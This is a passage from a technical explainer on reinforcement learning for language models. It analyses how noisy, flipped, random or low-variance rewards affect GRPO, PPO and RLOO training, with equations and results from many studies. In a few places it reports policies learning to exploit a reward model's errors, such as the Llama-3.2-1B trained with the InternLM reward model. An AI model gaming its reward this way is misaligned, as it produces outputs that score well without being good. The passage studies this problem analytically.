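In the same setting, the effect of reward noise depends on the mean square of $u$, by the variance formula from the start of this section. For the mean of a Gaussian policy with spread $\tau$, this is $1/\tau^2$, so the effect grows without limit as the policy becomes more certain. For the two-answer policy it is $p(1-p)$, which shrinks to zero. The ratio of noise to signal gets worse near the optimum for both policies, but the Gaussian policy's updates become very large while the two-answer policy's become tiny. A language model is closer to the two-answer case because it picks each token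 from a finite list. However, most developers train language models with Adam, which scales tiny gradients back up and so weakens the protection that small updates give against noise.

### Batch size and the gradient noise scale

The obvious response to a noisy gradient is a larger batch. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much one gains from it. They approximated the loss by a quadratic around the current parameters and chose the step size that improves it most. With a batch of $B$ examples, the expected improvement is

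$$\frac{\text{improvement with the exact gradient}}{1+B_{\text{noise}}/B}.$$

$B_{\text{noise}}$ is the gradient noise scale. If the loss curves equally in every direction, $B_{\text{noise}}$ equals the variance of a single example's gradient divided by the squared length of the average gradient, so it is the batch size at which signal equals noise. In the two-answer example with $D=0.1$ and $\sigma=1$, it is 400 at $p=0.5$.

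When the batch size is well below the noise scale, doubling it nearly doubles the progress per step, so training needs about the same total number of examples. Well above the noise scale, extra examples add little progress. When the batch size equals the noise scale, a step makes half the progress it would with the exact gradient. The noise scale should grow during training, because the average gradient shrinks while the variance stays roughly constant. McCandlish and colleagues also expected it to be larger where rewards are sparse.

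The noise scale predicted the critical batch size, above which larger batches bring little further benefit, to within an order of magnitude on most tasks, including seven Atari games. The critical batch size ranged from 20 for a small image model to at least 10 million observations for an agent playing the team version of the game Dota 2, and it typically grew tenfold or more within a run. These values came from training at many batch sizes, except for the Dota figure, which is the batch size that OpenAI's team used and is therefore a lower limit.

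Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) later tested the method on language models in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They branched off short runs at different batch sizes from checkpoints of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower than the critical batch size they measured, and for the larger model it didn't follow the same trend. They point out that the theory assumes plain gradient steps instead of Adam, and equal curvature in every direction.

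Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the noise scale in more than 400 training runs in *OpenGNS*. For GPT-style models, it tended to underestimate the critical batch size, though both reached values up to about a million tokens. The noise scale was similar across model sizes at the same loss, but for one model it changed nearly tenfold when they raised the learning rate by factors of 8 and 16. It is therefore reasonable to use the noise scale to think about batch size, but it is too unreliable for setting a precise value.

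Those language models were learning to predict text. The best measurements for reinforcement learning are in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* by Li, Wang and colleagues at Tencent (2026). They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with GRPO, using 64 to 4,096 prompts per update and 8 answers per prompt. If a gradient is nearly all noise, its length should be inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, which is an exponent of $-0.5$. Li and colleagues measured an exponent of $-0.468$ from 64 to 1,024 prompts, so even an update based on 8,192 answers was mostly noise.

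The last doubling of the batch, from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts, reduced the gradient's length to 82% of its previous value. If the gradient were pure noise, its length would have fallen to 71%. By the 2018 definition, this corresponds to a noise scale of very roughly 30,000 answers. That noise scale would give an exponent of about $-0.46$ over the smaller batches, close to the measured exponent.

The model learned even when its updates were mostly noise. Batches of 128 to 1,024 prompts all took about 123,000 answers to reach the same test accuracy, as long as the step size grew with the square root of the batch size. At 2,048 prompts, the model needed 60% more answers. Doubling the batch from 128 to 256 prompts without changing the step size took 67% more, because less noisy updates help little if the model doesn't move further on each one.

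Li and colleagues added no noise to the rewards, so nearly all of this variance probably came from the random choice of prompts and answers. Their sampler favoured prompts that the model solved about half the time. By the estimate above, a reward error with a standard deviation of 0.5 would double the variance from sampling answers on such prompts, so the model would need up to twice as many answers to make the same progress. On prompts that it solved one time in twenty, it could need six times as many.

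## How many wrong rewards can training tolerate?

The rating errors considered so far average zero, so they don't change the average update. Random flips of a right-or-wrong reward add noise and also shrink the average update. In REINFORCE or RLOO, they multiply it by $J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}$, the same factor by which they shrink the expected reward gap between correct and wrong answers. If both rates equal $f$, then $J = 1 - 2f$, so flipping 10% of verdicts leaves 80% of the average update, flipping 40% leaves 20%, and flipping half leaves nothing.

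GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and flips change that too. If the policy is right with probability $p$, the average reward is $q=f+Jp$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. In a large group, the average advantage of a correct answer is therefore $J/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ higher than that of a wrong one.

If a checker passes 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the policy is right half the time, then $J=0.5$. The average reward is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.497, so the gap is about 1.0. With a perfect checker, it would be $1/0.5=2.0$.

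### Learning, drift and reversal

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this gap into an equation for the whole course of training. As in the two-answer example, the average update to the log-odds is $p(1-p)$ times the gap. The probability $p$ in turn changes $p(1-p)$ times as fast as the log-odds. With small steps of size $\eta$, this gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2 .$$

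Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether $p$ rises or falls. If $J$ is above 0, $p$ rises toward 1. If $J$ is 0, the average update is zero and the policy only drifts with sampling noise. If $J$ is below 0, the checker passes wrong answers more often than correct ones, and $p$ falls toward 0. If the policy never produces a correct answer, $p$ stays at 0 whatever the value of $J$.

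The same rule holds for the total probability of correct answers when there are many correct and many wrong ones. Progress is slower if the policy spreads its probability over many answers. With ten equally likely answers of each kind, it starts ten times slower than with one of each. Training also concentrates the policy on whichever correct answer was most probable at the start. Random flips slow this down but don't change which answer training favors.

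Rad and colleagues conclude that, as long as $J$ is positive, noise changes how fast the policy learns but not what it eventually learns. They estimate that training with $J=0.5$ takes roughly twice as many steps. Their equation gives about the same slowdown for the checker above when the policy is right half the time, but a slowdown by a factor of more than four when it is right only 5% of the time ($p=0.05$). GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. When the policy is rarely right, rewards from a perfect checker vary little, so this division greatly amplifies the rare success. False positives keep the standard deviation high and remove most of this amplification.

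### A test on code

To test the equation, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems, using eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. They ran each answer against unit tests, then flipped verdicts at random, independently for each answer. Training lasted 1,410 updates. The table gives the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs.

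| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The directions of change match the prediction, but the decline at negative $J$ was far larger than the equation implies. The model lost 12.6 points at a $J$ of −0.1, but gained only 1.8 or 3.2 at 0.3, which is three times as far from zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that answers grew longer as the model got worse, hit the length limit and scored zero, which would have added false negatives and pushed $J$ lower still. Another possible reason is that wrong programs are much easier to write than correct ones, so a model that learns to write them on some problems can easily do so on the rest.

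At the same $J$ of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this with how fast the error rate falls late in training, but their equation implies the opposite. In it, the error rate eventually falls as $1/t^2$ if there are no false negatives and only as $1/t$ if there are some, so false negatives should do more damage.

The advantage gap is a better explanation. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, it is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. With groups of eight, false negatives often leave no rewards, and the figures are closer to 0.75 and 0.60. The two gaps are equal at $p=0.5$, and above that, false negatives shrink the gap more. So random false positives probably do more harm than false negatives only on hard problems, and false negatives could do more harm to a policy that is usually right.

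### Flipping whole questions or single answers

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for all four answers to each affected question. They trained on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO and no KL penalty, and tested on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

Qwen2.5-7B started at about 5% accuracy and peaked at 75.85% with clean rewards. With rewards flipped on 40% of questions, which leaves a $J$ of 0.2, it peaked at 72.02%. With 50% flipped, it failed to learn. Qwen2.5-3B also tolerated 40%, though it learned more slowly. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to zero with 30% flipped, although $J$ is 0.4 at that level and the equation predicts slower improvement.

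The Qwen model could get most of the gain without anyone checking its answers, which makes its result less impressive. Lv and colleagues also tried rewarding it only for using phrases from a list of 40, such as "First I need to", whether or not its answers were correct. Its score peaked at 70.21%, then declined as its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of room to answer. The run with 40% flips peaked less than two points higher. Lv and colleagues infer that the model had already learned to reason in pretraining and that reinforcement learning mainly brought out that ability. If so, MATH-500 scores from such a low start are a weak test of how much noise a model can tolerate while learning something new.

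They found that training tolerated fewer wrong rewards on open-ended questions, where they trained Qwen2.5-7B against reward models of different accuracy. In GPT-4o's comparisons, the policy trained with an 85% accurate reward model had a net win rate of only 4% over the one trained with a 75% accurate model, but about 25% over the one trained with a 65% accurate model. The least accurate model's scores also clustered around the midpoint, so its errors may not be the only reason its policy did worse.

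Lv and colleagues flipped rewards for whole questions because they expected flipping them for single answers to do little harm beyond slowing convergence, though they give no figures for this. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found the opposite in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained on 374 short Python problems with GRPO and scored each answer by the share of three unit tests it passed. The table shows the final score (out of 100) on 90 held-out problems after training with 10% of test results flipped in one of four patterns.

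| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| Every test for every answer in the group | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| One test, for every answer in the group | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| Every test, for one answer | 86.3 | 83.5 |
| One test, for one answer | 85.2 | 86.4 |

Most of these figures come from one or two runs, so the smaller differences mean little. Still, for both models, flipping whole groups caused no measurable drop, while flipping single answers caused a drop of two to five points.

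The way GRPO calculates advantages could explain this. A whole-group flip changes each reward $r$ to $1-r$, which reverses the sign of every advantage. At a flip rate of $f$, the average advantage is $(1-f)A-fA=(1-2f)A$, which keeps the sign of $A$ when $f<0.5$. If all the answers in a group are correct, a whole-group flip leaves every advantage at zero, but independent flips can make the advantages nonzero. In a group of eight correct answers, a 10% independent flip rate changes at least one reward 57% of the time. If it changes exactly one, GRPO gives that correct answer an advantage of −2.65. These errors cancel on average, but they add noise to groups that should have contributed nothing, and such groups become common as the policy improves.

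PPO works differently because it gets its baseline from a second network. If that network predicts a high reward and a flip sets every answer's reward to zero, PPO makes all the answers less probable, even if all are correct. So each team's conclusion may be correct for the algorithm it used.

Plesner and colleagues also varied the rate of whole-group flips for Qwen3 8B. Averaged over two late evaluations, the score stayed within one point of the clean result of 89.0 at rates up to 20%, though the uncertainty at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The score was 2.0 points below the clean result at 30% and dropped substantially at 40%. The model also got some help from a penalty for answers without a code block, which the team never corrupted. Part of the rise from a starting score of 48.7 came from learning to finish answers, since early ones often hit the length limit.

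Real checkers fall somewhere between these patterns. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between checker errors on answers to the same question, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means they always occur together. The errors depended on the form of the answer, so they are likely to recur, which makes them less benign than Plesner and colleagues' whole-group flips, which the team redrew each time a problem came up.

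### Why noisy runs end below clean ones

In Rad and colleagues' equation, every positive $J$ leads to the same endpoint. But their noisy runs finished below the clean one, and they don't say where longer runs would have ended.

The most obvious reason is the training budget. Experiments usually compare runs after the same number of updates, so even a pure delay shows up as lower accuracy, and the delay grows as the policy improves. Suppose a checker passes 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the policy starts out right half the time. According to the equation, training with this checker takes 2.3 times as long as with a perfect one to reach 90% accuracy, 4.6 times as long to reach 99%, and 13 times as long to reach 99.9%. The delay grows because, once nearly all answers are correct, false negatives account for most of the variation in reward, and the few wrong answers no longer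 stand out. Without false negatives, the delay would level off at a factor of $1/\sqrt{J}$, or about 1.4 for the same $J$.

The equation also describes one training problem at a time and predicts accuracy on that problem, while experiments measure accuracy on new problems. A model trained with noisy rewards can master its training set and still generalize differently from one trained with clean rewards, and the equation doesn't guarantee that more training will remove that difference.

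The loss from wrong rewards also depends on training settings. In a study of noise-corrected GRPO, Gupta and Joshi report losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from independent reward flips. The study's uncorrected runs made a fixed number of passes through the data and used a KL penalty, which itself changes the endpoint of training. They also omitted the usual clipping of large updates. Restoring the clipping in a short test raised the noisy result by about 6 points, so some of the loss came from unstable training.

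Instability may also be part of why Llama-3.1-8B collapsed. The equation describes only the average update, without the noise around it. With 30% of verdicts flipped independently, the average update is 0.4 times its size with clean rewards. To keep the same signal-to-noise ratio as with clean rewards, training would need about 6 times as many answers at $p=0.5$ and about 29 times as many at $p=0.05$. A step size that works with clean rewards could therefore be far too large with noisy ones, especially for a model that is rarely right.

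But this can't be the full explanation, since Qwen2.5-7B also started at 5% and tolerated more noise. At that accuracy, flipping 40% of rewards would multiply the number of answers needed by more than 100, yet Qwen learned within about 130 updates. It probably made a general change that helped on nearly every problem, such as reasoning in a style it already knew. The phrase experiment suggests that Qwen could make such a change, while Llama may have had no equally easy way to improve.

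### Can random rewards improve a model?

A policy should learn nothing from a coin-flip reward, for which $J$ is 0. However, Shao and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards often brought no gain for Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models, and Gupta and Joshi note that the gains largely vanished on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics contest. The effect exists on one benchmark for some models, and researchers disagree about its cause.

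Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement from random rewards to clipping. Clipping, which GRPO inherits from PPO, limits how far one round of updates can raise a token's probability, typically to 1.2 times its old value. A token at 1% reaches this limit at 1.2%, whereas a token at 90% never reaches its limit, which would be 108%. Random rewards push tokens up as often as down, but clipping removes some of the upward pushes on rare tokens. Over time, the model does more of what it already tended to do. In Qwen2.5-Math, that included reasoning in the form of code, and answers reached that way were more often correct.

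Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping is too weak to explain the gains from random rewards. In their runs, it affected only about 0.1% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is not decisive, because the unclipped part points in random directions when rewards are random. Its total therefore grows only with the square root of the number of updates, while a consistent bias grows in proportion to the number of updates. A bias one seventeenth of the size would catch up after about 300 updates. Their training runs are better evidence, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it.

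Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A small push toward Qwen's most confident answers could therefore bring out solutions it had memorised. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this with newly generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen. Only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Random rewards gave unstable results, and inverted rewards, where $J$ is negative, led to rapid collapse, as the equation predicts.

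Chen and colleagues reply that the effect depends on how strong the model is on the problems at hand. With random rewards and no clipping, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, or trained on that stronger model's answers, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 updates before its gradients exploded. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is weaker but may also have seen the test, did not improve as much. When they trained on harder contest problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without much improvement, while the distilled Llama and the larger QwQ-32B improved early on.

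This shows that random rewards don't always help a model that has seen the test. The gains may still require that exposure, because the distilled Llama's base model and its teacher both show signs of contamination on MATH-500, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

Their mathematical argument has a similar gap. They calculate how much advantage correct answers lose when rewards are random. In a group of $G$ answers with $n$ correct, the expected loss is $n(G-n)/G$, which is small when nearly all the answers are correct. But this is all the advantage that correct answers would have had with perfect rewards, so random rewards leave them with none on average. This may explain why strong models have little to lose from random rewards, but not why they would improve.

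Part of the gain may come from how researchers measured the original models' performance. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, compared their trained models with baselines that were too low. They say a trained model should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training. A model that starts with badly formatted answers can score much higher by fixing the format, without getting better at mathematics. Chen and colleagues also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes made reasoning worse.

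*Spurious Rewards* also reports a gain of 24.6 points from rewarding incorrect labels. This may partly be because some of those labels were correct. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) summarises a study which found that a supposedly all-wrong training set contained many correct answers, and that labels that were actually wrong did much more damage.

The revised abstract of *Spurious Rewards* describes the gains from random rewards as not reflecting genuine improvements in capability. The rival explanations don't require random rewards to carry information about which answers are correct, so they are consistent with the result that learning from the reward itself needs a positive $J$. But they make it harder to interpret a noisy run that improves, because some of the improvement might have happened with any reward. A control run with random rewards can separate that part from the improvement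 that depends on the reward. Rad and colleagues' run with $J=0$ gained only 0.6 points on code, and Lv and colleagues' run with half the questions flipped failed to learn, so in both experiments the gains at positive $J$ depended on the reward.

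## Can an accurate reward model still produce no improvement?

A positive $J$ means the scores favour correct answers on average, but progress also depends on how far apart the scores are. In the two-answer example, any reward model that scores the good answer higher is perfectly accurate. But if the gap $\Delta$ is 0.001 instead of 1, the average update, $p(1-p)\Delta$, is a thousand times smaller.

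Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs it orders correctly. Razin and colleagues argue that they should also look at reward variance, how widely the scores spread over the answers the current policy is likely to give. Reward variance equals half the average squared score gap between two answers drawn from the policy, so in the two-answer example it is $p(1-p)\Delta^2$. Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gaps or, when measured on a fixed set of pairs, on the policy.

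### Why the gradient vanishes

Let $v$ be the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts, with all rewards between −1 and 1. Razin and colleagues prove that the time $t$ needed to raise the average reward on any prompt by a chosen amount satisfies

$$t\;\ge\;\frac{C}{L^2K^2}\,v^{-1/3}.$$

Here $L$ is the maximum answer length in tokens, $K$ measures how strongly the policy's token scores respond to its parameters, and $C$ depends on the chosen amount and the KL penalty. The limit holds for both the true reward and the proxy.

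The proof splits the answers by whether their score is within a distance $c$ of the average. Answers within that distance have small advantages, so together they add at most $2LKc$ to the gradient. The others may have large advantages, but Chebyshev's inequality limits their total probability to $v/c^2$, so they add at most $4LKv/c^2$. Setting $c=v^{1/3}$ makes both bounds proportional to $v^{1/3}$, and their sum limits the gradient to $6LKv^{1/3}$.

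The rest of the proof shows that the variance $v$ can grow at a rate of at most a constant times $v^{4/3}$. A variance that starts small therefore stays small for a long time, and so does the gradient.

The cube root is only a lower limit on the slowdown. If the gap in the two-answer example shrinks by a factor of 10, the variance shrinks by a factor of 100 and training takes 10 times as long, while the theorem guarantees a slowdown of at least a factor of 4.6.

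Razin and colleagues also show that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward. They construct another reward model that gives a single good answer a high score and ranks all the others backwards. With 100 possible answers, this model orders only 2% of pairs correctly, but the policy learns quickly if it already gives the good answer fairly often. These are extreme cases, but by the same theorem, at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models improve the policy quickly and others slowly.

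Accuracy matters more if the developer skips training and instead samples several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Only the order of the scores affects that choice, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

### Small gaps and noise together

The theorem assumes exact gradients, so sampling noise doesn't cause this failure. Larger batches don't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of the same tiny gradient.

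If the gradient were exact and there were no KL penalty, multiplying every reward by ten would make training ten times as fast. Adam does much the same by scaling up small gradients. But real gradients are estimates, and Razin and colleagues warn that noise may dominate the estimate when reward variance is low. Scaling the rewards amplifies that noise too. In their preliminary experiments, scaling did not change the results.

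The two problems combine because the signal-to-noise ratio in the two-answer example is proportional to the reward variance. When the score gap is small, a fixed amount of noise can therefore dominate the signal, even if the reward model is perfectly accurate.

GRPO rescales each group of answers separately, which has the same drawback. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) points out that dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies noise when the true scores are close together. Removing the division improved results with noisy reward-model scores but made little difference with exact right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics.

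With a KL penalty, a small reward gap limits how much the policy can improve, even with exact gradients and unlimited time. At $\beta=0.1$, a gap of 1 raises $p$ from 0.2 to above 0.999, but a gap of 0.1 raises it only to about 0.40.

### Training Pythia with seven rewards

Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO on prompts from UltraFeedback. They treated the scores of ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true reward. They then fitted five reward models to pairs of answers labelled by ArmoRM, varying how many of the pairs came from the policy. They made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing them.

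| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted, 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Fitted, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Fitted, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Fitted, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Fitted, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

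The squeezed reward was perfectly accurate, but training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, even training directly on the true reward was slower than training on a fitted model.

After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

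These correlations come from only six reward models. The rank correlation between variance and true-reward gain was 0.71, but six unrelated pairs of numbers would give a correlation at least that far from zero about 14% of the time. Among the five fitted models, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers also rose together, so we can't tell from them which one mattered. The squeezed reward is better evidence, because it ranks answers the same way as the true reward and differs only in the gaps between scores.

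The advantage of the fitted models was temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner than with direct training, and it could fall as the policy learned to exploit the reward model's errors. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward with less drift from the initial policy. High variance therefore helps most in a short run, and accuracy matters more as the run gets longer.

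### Raising the variance on purpose

*Prompt replay* (2026) favours prompts that the policy solves about half the time, where the variance of a right-or-wrong reward is highest. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) cites the cube-root theorem as a reason to spend more samples on high-variance prompts, since most prompts are already easy or still too hard.

*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) instead adjusts the scores to raise their variance under the initial policy, and concludes from the same theorem that training will be faster. This doesn't follow, because the theorem gives only a minimum training time, which can fall without the actual time falling. *MMR1* (2025) has a more useful result, showing that the expected improvement from a plain REINFORCE update is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. But this improvement is measured by the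 reward used for training, so it helps only if the larger score gaps favour better answers.

### The best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on which answers the policy gives, so the same reward model can give one policy's answers a wide range of scores and another's nearly identical scores. Suppose a prompt has two excellent answers, and each of two reward models gives a high score to only one of them. A policy that already gives the first answer fairly often learns quickly from the reward model that favours that answer. If the policy almost never gives the second answer, the other reward model gives nearly all of the policy's answers the same low score, so the policy learns slowly from it. Razin and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long, and that a different starting policy can reverse which reward model is better.

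They also trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models with four public reward models, and found that the best reward model varied by policy. RM-Gemma-2B produced the highest variance for every policy and the largest increase in its own score. Because it was inaccurate, however, it did not produce the largest increase in true reward.

Shang and colleagues found a more extreme case when they trained each of four small language models with 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. The table shows the change in true reward for three of the reward models. Each reward model's accuracy is the same for every policy because they measured it on the same UltraFeedback pairs.

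| Reward model | Accuracy | OLMo-2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| internlm2-1_8b-reward | 82.8% | +0.281 | +0.220 | −1.945 | −0.969 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 77.8% | +0.275 | +0.329 | +0.403 | +2.011 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 85.0% | +0.218 | +0.374 | +0.457 | +2.257 |

The InternLM reward model was the best of all 13 for OLMo and the worst for the other three policies. A GPT judge preferred the Llama-3.2-1B trained with it to the original in only 0.9% of comparisons. The policy probably learned to produce answers that this reward model scored far too highly. A flat objective can't explain the result, because the policy clearly changed a lot during training.

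### Mediocre answers can attract probability

An accurate reward can cause a stall even when its variance isn't low at the start. Shang and colleagues used exact gradients to simulate a policy that gives the best answer (true reward 1) 5% of the time, a mediocre one (0.8) 50% of the time and three bad ones (−1) 15% of the time each. The average reward is zero.

If the answers have nothing in common, the log-score of the best answer grows at $0.05\times1=0.05$ and that of the mediocre one at $0.5\times0.8=0.40$. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the best answer becomes less probable at first. The policy concentrates on the mediocre answer and then stops improving, since it rarely produces anything better.

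If the mediocre answer's proxy reward is changed to −1, the average falls to −0.9. Only the best answer then has a positive advantage, so its probability rises from the start. In this example, the inaccurate reward is more effective than the true one.

You couldn't tell this from the initial reward variance, which is 0.82 with the true reward and only 0.19 with the inaccurate one. The problem appears later, once the policy gives the mediocre answer 99% of the time and the best one 1%. The variance of the true reward is then about 0.0004.

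Shang and colleagues prove that the extra delay grows without limit as the best answer's initial probability $\pi$ shrinks, but the guaranteed difference grows slowly. The time is at least of order $\pi^{-14/13}$ with the true reward and at most of order $\pi^{-1}$ with the altered one. Ignoring constants, these bounds differ by a factor of only about two when $\pi$ is 1 in 10,000.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

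Shang and colleagues use this analysis to classify reward errors by their effect on the true reward during training. An error is beneficial if it gives a low score to a mediocre answer that would otherwise draw probability away from a better one.

Errors are usually benign when the wrong score is still below the policy's average, because the answer then tends to lose probability anyway. The exception is an error that gives the best answer a low score. Errors are also benign when the policy almost never gives the affected answer. The proof of this requires the answer's initial probability to be exponentially small in the length of training, so the guarantee is weak for long runs.

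The most obvious harmful error is scoring a bad answer above the best one, which the policy can exploit. Giving a common bad answer a middling score can also be harmful, because the policy may stall at that answer just as it does at a mediocre one, even though the reward model still ranks the best answer first.

These categories depend on how similar the answers are, since an update on one answer also changes the probability of others. If the mediocre and best answers resemble each other, rewarding the mediocre one can help the policy reach the best one, and may even be necessary. If updates that make one more likely make the other less likely, the delay gets longer.

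An experiment with partial credit shows the same effect in a real language model. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each constraint the answer met, and the other gave one point only if it met both.

When one constraint was much easier at the start, the policy trained with partial credit could end up learning only that one. With the all-or-nothing reward, it learned both constraints in about half of the runs and neither in the rest, depending on whether it happened to sample enough fully correct answers. Both rewards tended to work when the policy was about equally likely to satisfy each constraint at the start. Either reward can therefore fail when fully correct answers are rare.

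### Can a better accuracy measure predict the result?

Shang and colleagues used their categories to create a harm-aware version of ranking accuracy. It doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average, which they estimate from 10 sampled answers per prompt. Across the 13 reward models, this version usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did.

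The rank correlation between accuracy on the training prompts and the policy's gain stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. Weighting the pairs by how probable their answers were under the policy didn't consistently help. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a public benchmark, predicted the gain less well and was negatively correlated with it.

The measure also missed the worst failure. For Llama-3.2-1B, it gave the InternLM reward model 85.0%, higher than the 82.2% it gave a Skywork model that raised the true reward by 0.362. Forgiving mistakes about low-scoring answers doesn't reveal high-scoring bad answers that are missing from the test pairs. A short trial run with the intended policy, checked against a separate measure of quality, would probably be more informative.

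### Can added noise speed up training?

In *ReDit*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) took the argument for reward variance further by deliberately adding noise to the rewards. They trained models with GRPO, using rewards from right-or-wrong checks and similar rules, and added independent random noise to each answer's reward before computing the advantages. The noise averaged zero and was usually no larger than about 0.05.

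The table shows the accuracy of 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on two sets of mathematics problems and one of geometry problems with diagrams.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | Geometry3K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.91% | 39.00% | 40.43% |
| GRPO | 89.07% | 48.01% | 43.10% |
| GRPO with Gaussian noise | 90.76% | 52.55% | 44.67% |

With noise, the models took about 1,000 steps to pass the accuracy that ordinary GRPO reached after 9,000. Noise ten times as large hurt performance. Adding noise made no visible difference when the rewards were continuous scores from a reward model instead of discrete values.

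The cube-root theorem concerns differences between the answers' expected scores. Fresh noise leaves those differences unchanged, so it can't make a flat objective steeper. The theorem therefore doesn't support Wei and colleagues' explanation for the faster training, which adds the variance of the noise to the theorem's reward variance.

The effect would be far too small even if the formula applied. Their Gaussian noise has a variance of about 0.0008, while a right-or-wrong reward has a variance of 0.25 at $p=0.5$. Adding the two variances lowers the theorem's minimum time by about 0.1% at $p=0.5$ and by less than 3% at $p=0.01$.

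A more likely explanation involves groups in which every answer has the same reward. GRPO normally learns nothing from these groups. If the policy is right 95% of the time, all eight answers are correct in 66% of groups of eight. Noise breaks these ties, and GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the noise itself, so even tiny noise produces advantages of ordinary size. This explanation also fits the test with continuous scores, where exact ties are rare.

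The resulting updates still contain no information about which answers are better. For tied groups, the method amounts to training on random rewards, which can change a model's behaviour through side effects such as clipping. Wei and colleagues knew that random rewards could improve Qwen models, so they also tested Llama and Mistral models on GSM8K. Those models improved too, so a peculiarity of Qwen can't fully explain the gains.

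The noise may also have stabilised the optimiser. In ordinary GRPO, the gradient norm sometimes fell below 0.01 and sometimes rose above 5. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so after a series of tied groups it could take an oversized step at the next informative group. Constant noise would keep the divisor from getting so small. This is speculative, but it could explain why noise helped a baseline that was already unstable.

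Neither explanation fits all the results. Noise also raised GSM8K accuracy by 1.56 points with Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation and so doesn't magnify the noise in tied groups. The method beat both gradient clipping, which limits very large updates, and dynamic sampling, which replaces tied groups with informative ones. Separate tests that add noise only to tied groups or only to the other groups would help show where the improvement comes from.

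## Which reward errors do not average out?

Wei and colleagues drew fresh noise for every answer, but a frozen reward model's errors are fixed. Let $e(y)$ be the error on answer $y$, so that the policy trains on $r(y)+e(y)$. With $u$ again the direction that makes the sampled answer more probable, the average update is

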